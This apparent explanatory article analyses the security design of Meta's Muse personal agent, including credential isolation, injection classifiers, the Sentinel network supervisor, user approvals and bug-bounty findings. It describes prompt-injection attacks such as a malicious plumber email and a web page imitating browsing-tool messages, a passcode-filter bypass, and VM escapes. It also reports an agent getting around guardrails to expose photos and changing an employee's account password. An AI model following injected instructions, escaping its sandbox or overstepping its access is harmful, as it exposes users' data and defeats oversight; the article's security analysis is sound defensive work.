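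According to AI Central's *Zuckerberg's Persistent Assistant*, a separate service stores the real passwords outside the sandbox and gives the agent stand-ins, which work only because the system replaces them with the real credentials as a request leaves for the internet. Anthropic says the advantage of this kind of design is that credentials that never enter a sandbox can't leak from it, whether because of an attacker, the user or the model.

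Muse's handling of passwords comes close to the deterministic protection that Meta claims for its rule. A hijacked Muse can still misuse an account while it is connected, but it can't give the attacker the password to use later from another computer. Payments work similarly. Stripe's payment service, Link, generates a single-use card number, so Muse never handles the user's real card details.

Another service outside the cell runs models and classifiers that look for prompt injections and other dangers in what the harness sends to Muse's main model and in what the model returns. A hijacked agent can't simply switch them off, because they run outside the area it controls, but they are filters and will miss some attacks.

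The last part is Sentinel, which runs on the same machine as Muse but as a separate process. Nothing Muse does can reach the internet unless Sentinel approves it, and Sentinel can ask the user for permission. Meta calls Sentinel an agent, which suggests that a language model makes at least some of its decisions.

Checking requests at the network makes sense for Muse. Sheasha says that Muse builds its own tools and can write its own connectors to outside services. Meta's engineers can't label those tools in advance. But a tool has to use the network to reach anyone outside, so Sentinel can check its requests without knowing how the tool works.

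### One email, step by step

Suppose a plumber has emailed to offer a visit on Tuesday or Thursday, and the user asks Muse to reply and accept Thursday.

1. The user's app sends the request directly to their virtual machine, where the harness adds it to the context window.
2. The harness sends the context to the main model, and the classifiers inspect it on the way. The model responds with a request to open the plumber's email.
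3. The request leaves the runtime cell with a stand-in for the user's email credentials. Sentinel approves it, and the system adds the real credentials at the network boundary.
4. The email arrives in the cell. The context window now contains private data and text that an outsider wrote. The classifiers inspect it when the harness next calls the model.
5. The model writes a reply and asks to send it. Sending email is one of the sensitive actions that need the user's permission, so the request waits.
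6. The user approves, and the email goes out with the real credentials. Muse records the action in an audit trail that the user can read.

Suppose the "plumber" is an attacker whose email includes an instruction to add the user's recent bank messages to the reply. The classifiers may recognise the instruction at the fourth step, and if they miss it, the model may still ignore it. If both fail, the isolation and the hidden credentials won't help, because Muse has legitimate access to the mailbox. The reply is also addressed to the person the user named, so the bank messages are the only thing wrong with it. Either Sentinel has to notice them or the user has to read the draft to the end.

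If the instruction were to forward the messages to a new address, it would be easier for Sentinel and the user to catch, because a request to write to an unknown recipient looks suspicious even to someone who doesn't read the message.

### How Muse compares with the rule

| Part of Muse | Effect on the three properties |
|---|---|
| Browser and connected services | Provide all three |
| Virtual machine and runtime cell | Limit B by keeping the agent away from other users' data, Meta's systems and the most sensitive parts of the user's own machine |
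| Credential service | Limits B: Muse can use an account but can't see its password |
| Classifiers | Make A less dangerous by catching some malicious text |
| Sentinel | Supervises C whenever an action uses the internet |
| User approval | Supervises C for sensitive actions, such as purchases |
| Access settings | Can remove part of C, for instance by letting Muse read email but not send it |

None of these parts removes a whole property. With read-only access to email, Muse can still browse the web and fill in forms, and if hijacked, it can put private data in a form as easily as in an email. Muse therefore depends on the rule's exception for supervised agents.

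Muse uses human approval for emails and purchases. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that users can approve smaller actions in advance, with the permission limited to a particular task, service, transaction or period of time. Meta's executives told Axios they were mindful that people asked to approve every small action may start approving by reflex. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests this concern is justified. But actions approved in advance depend on Sentinel alone, so Sentinel has to be the "reliable means of validation" that the rule accepts in place of a person.

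The user partly decides how much depends on Sentinel. Someone selling a bicycle might let Muse answer buyers for a week without asking. If a malicious message from a buyer hijacks Muse on the second day, the permission still covers its replies to that buyer for five more days. Permission to answer questions about the bicycle but not share anything from the user's other accounts would be safer if Sentinel could enforce it. To do that, Sentinel would have to judge what a message contains, which is much harder than checking who receives it.

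Meta's *Practical AI Agent Security*, the post that introduced the rule, names three harms that a prompt injection can cause: stealing private data, forcing the agent to act on the user's behalf, and disrupting systems. Sentinel is well placed to stop the first two because the data or action usually has to cross the network. But some disruption can happen without network traffic. A hijacked Muse could delete the user's working files or save a false memory, and a process that checks only internet traffic would have nothing to examine.

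A false memory could do lasting harm because Muse uses its memory to make suggestions and carry out later tasks. Users can tell Muse to forget something, but they first have to notice that it is wrong. Muse's memory also makes it hard to apply the rule's per-session limit, since Muse may work on a task for weeks and carry its notes from one day to the next.

### What the bug bounty found

Meta's bug bounty program pays outside researchers who find security flaws in Muse and report them privately. The program was invitation-only before the launch and opened to everyone on 8 September. Rewards go up to $300,000, which according to Koebler is for escaping the virtual machine and reaching Meta's own production services or internal networks. A successful prompt injection that affects one user can earn up to $130,000. The higher reward for an escape is reasonable because an escape might expose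 a great many people.

Meta published results on 2 November. eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained* reports that researchers had made more than 630 submissions, 64 of them valid, and that Meta had paid about $1.2 million. The article describes five of the findings.

| Finding | Award | Type of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders could get past a login check on machines used to test Muse | $300,000 | Ordinary software flaw |
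| A web page imitated messages from Muse's browsing tool | $90,000 | Prompt injection |
| Specially formatted text got past a filter for one-time passcodes in email | $90,000 | Failure of a filter that protects accounts |
| A malicious Android app could load an attacker's page in a privileged part of the Muse app | $50,000 | Ordinary software flaw |
| Someone with access to a user's Mac could run code through Muse's automatic updates | $1,000 | Ordinary software flaw |

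These five awards add up to $531,000, or about 44% of the total. The other 59 findings earned an average of about $11,300. eWEEK doesn't break them down by type, so the table can't show what share of Muse's known flaws were prompt injections.

The Rule of Two limits only what an attacker can do through the model. It doesn't protect against a faulty login check, because an attacker who gets past that check doesn't need the model.

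### Failures of the defenses against prompt injection

In the $90,000 prompt injection, the imitation messages led Muse to take actions that its safeguards should have blocked. The attack resembles the false-data attacks that Choi and colleagues tested, in which a model treats an outsider's text as a record from a reliable source.

It isn't clear which safeguards failed. If the page fooled only the model, Meta's design already accounted for that. But if Sentinel then let a harmful action through, the supervision the rule requires for Muse also failed.

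Meta responded by improving its classifiers, which it says now detect the original technique and 100 variations. eWEEK points out that the disclosure includes no independent check of this result and no false-alarm rate. The 100 variations are also a fixed test, and attackers can use variations outside it. Fixed tests made the defenses in Nasr and colleagues' study look stronger than they were.

The passcode filter protects against a different step in an attack, the use of emailed codes to take over the user's other accounts. Meta had seen something similar in its own tests, when Muse, known internally as Hatch, reportedly changed the password of an employee's health-tracking account. Hiding the codes limits property B without removing the agent's access to the mailbox, but the filter has to recognise codes in any format.

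Another flaw became public on 25 September, when the technology publication The Information reported on an internal Meta document. According to Asianet Newsable's *META Stock Drops 3.4%*, the attacker had to get a user to ask Muse to process a link to a malicious page. If the user then pressed "allow" on a prompt containing a security notice, the attacker could have reached the virtual machine holding the user's emails and files. Meta first rated the incident SEV-2, which Reuters describes as the third-highest of five levels. It later lowered the rating, saying it had miscategorised the flaw.

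Meta made the warning more visible. This may help, since people can't act on a warning they miss, but the user still makes the final decision, having just asked for a summary and wanting to see it. The reports don't establish whether the page misled the model or exploited a fault in ordinary code. In either case, a stranger could reach the user's files once the user pressed a button.

### Ordinary software flaws

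The $300,000 flaw was in a login check that accepted any request carrying a particular marker. An internal program added the marker, so it was supposed to prove that a request came from inside the system. After Meta moved the system to a new setup, outside requests could carry the marker too. About four months before the launch, a researcher used this to reach conversations and access tokens on machines that Meta staff were using for tests. Meta shut down the service and fixed the flaw. eWEEK notes that the disclosure doesn't establish that anyone compromised the accounts of Muse's public users.

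The flaws in Muse's isolation could have been more serious. A mistake in the software that separates a virtual machine from the physical computer it runs on can let a program escape to that computer or to other people's machines. Koebler reports that Meta's engineers found several such flaws in the weeks before the launch, at least one of them related to a Linux weakness that became known in July.

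In an internal post of 18 September, three Meta executives described a "sudden spike in reported KVM escapes" (KVM is the Linux software that runs the virtual machines). Engineers had begun an urgent effort on 27 August to strengthen Muse's defenses. They reduced the number of systems the agents could reach and restricted where the computers running the agents could connect. The flaws were serious enough that staff raised them with Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive.

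A source at Meta told Koebler that the company had rushed out "half-baked protections" to avoid delaying the launch, and that many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. Meta said it was proud of its work to make Muse safe. The internal post confirms that Meta was in a hurry, but the prediction of a breach comes from one anonymous source. Koebler also notes that such a security push isn't necessarily unusual before a major launch.

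Anyone with a Muse account could have been the attacker in these cases. Meta's rule is mostly about protecting the user, but a company that runs agents for the public also has to protect itself and its other customers from some of its users. A malicious user doesn't need a prompt injection, because they can tell their own agent to attack the machine it runs on.

In November, TechRadar reported in *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* that security researchers at NebuSec had found flaws that could let a malicious web page expose a user's conversations, memories and credentials. According to TechRadar, Meta fixed all the flaws before NebuSec published its findings.

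Some of Muse's problems involved no attacker. eWEEK reports that Meta paused a feature for sharing conversations after sensitive ones became publicly discoverable. AI Central cites a Reuters report that one agent got around its guardrails during employees' tests and exposed personal iCloud photos. Meta vice president Vishal Shah told Reuters that errors were inevitable but that the team had built the whole architecture around safety, security and privacy.

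Meta has also announced a version called Muse Confidential VM, which would encrypt the whole machine with a key that only the user holds. At launch, company policy limited what Meta's employees could see, and encryption would protect users from the company more firmly than policy. It would do little against prompt injection, because the agent has to read the user's data to be useful, and an attacker who controls the agent can read whatever it reads.

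### Would a two-property Muse have been safer?

Removing a property would have made some of these failures harmless and left others almost unchanged. One web page imitated Muse's browsing tool. An [AB] Muse might have treated the page as genuine but couldn't have acted on it. An [AC] Muse could have acted, but without access to anything valuable, and a [BC] Muse would never have opened the page. The passcode flaw would also have mattered much less, since an [AB] agent could read a code but not enter it anywhere.

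The escapes are different because the weakness was in the software underneath the agent, so an [AC] research agent on the same computers would have posed almost the same danger to Meta's databases. The faulty login check would have exposed less if Muse had lacked property B, because there would have been fewer conversations and tokens worth stealing. Removing A or C instead would have left the flaw just as serious.

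The record supports a limited criticism of relying on supervision and isolation. Within two months of the launch, Meta had confirmed that researchers could get past its safeguards with a web page and past its passcode filter with unusual formatting. Meta fixed both, but each fix addresses a known weakness and leaves Muse with the same abilities, so the next successful attack could do as much damage. Keeping credentials away from the agent is a sound limit that inconveniences users very little, and Meta could add it while keeping all three properties. It works only if the isolation holds, which is one reason escapes are so serious.

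The bounty figures can't show how often attacks on Muse succeed, because they include only what researchers chose to look for and report. A large reward also attracts more researchers. A product with no bounty might have no reports and far worse security. The lack of a confirmed attack on the public doesn't show that nobody has tried, since an attacker who steals a few emails has good reason to keep quiet.

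No version of Muse limited to two properties exists, so nobody can compare its record with the full version's. Meta could run the comparison by giving testers the full Muse and an [AB] version that can't send or change anything without approval, then counting the harmful outcomes and completed tasks for each. If 0.1% of attacks succeed against the full version, testers would have to make about 3,000 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing even one success. The [AB] version would need testing too, in case Meta had overlooked a way for the agent to send something out.
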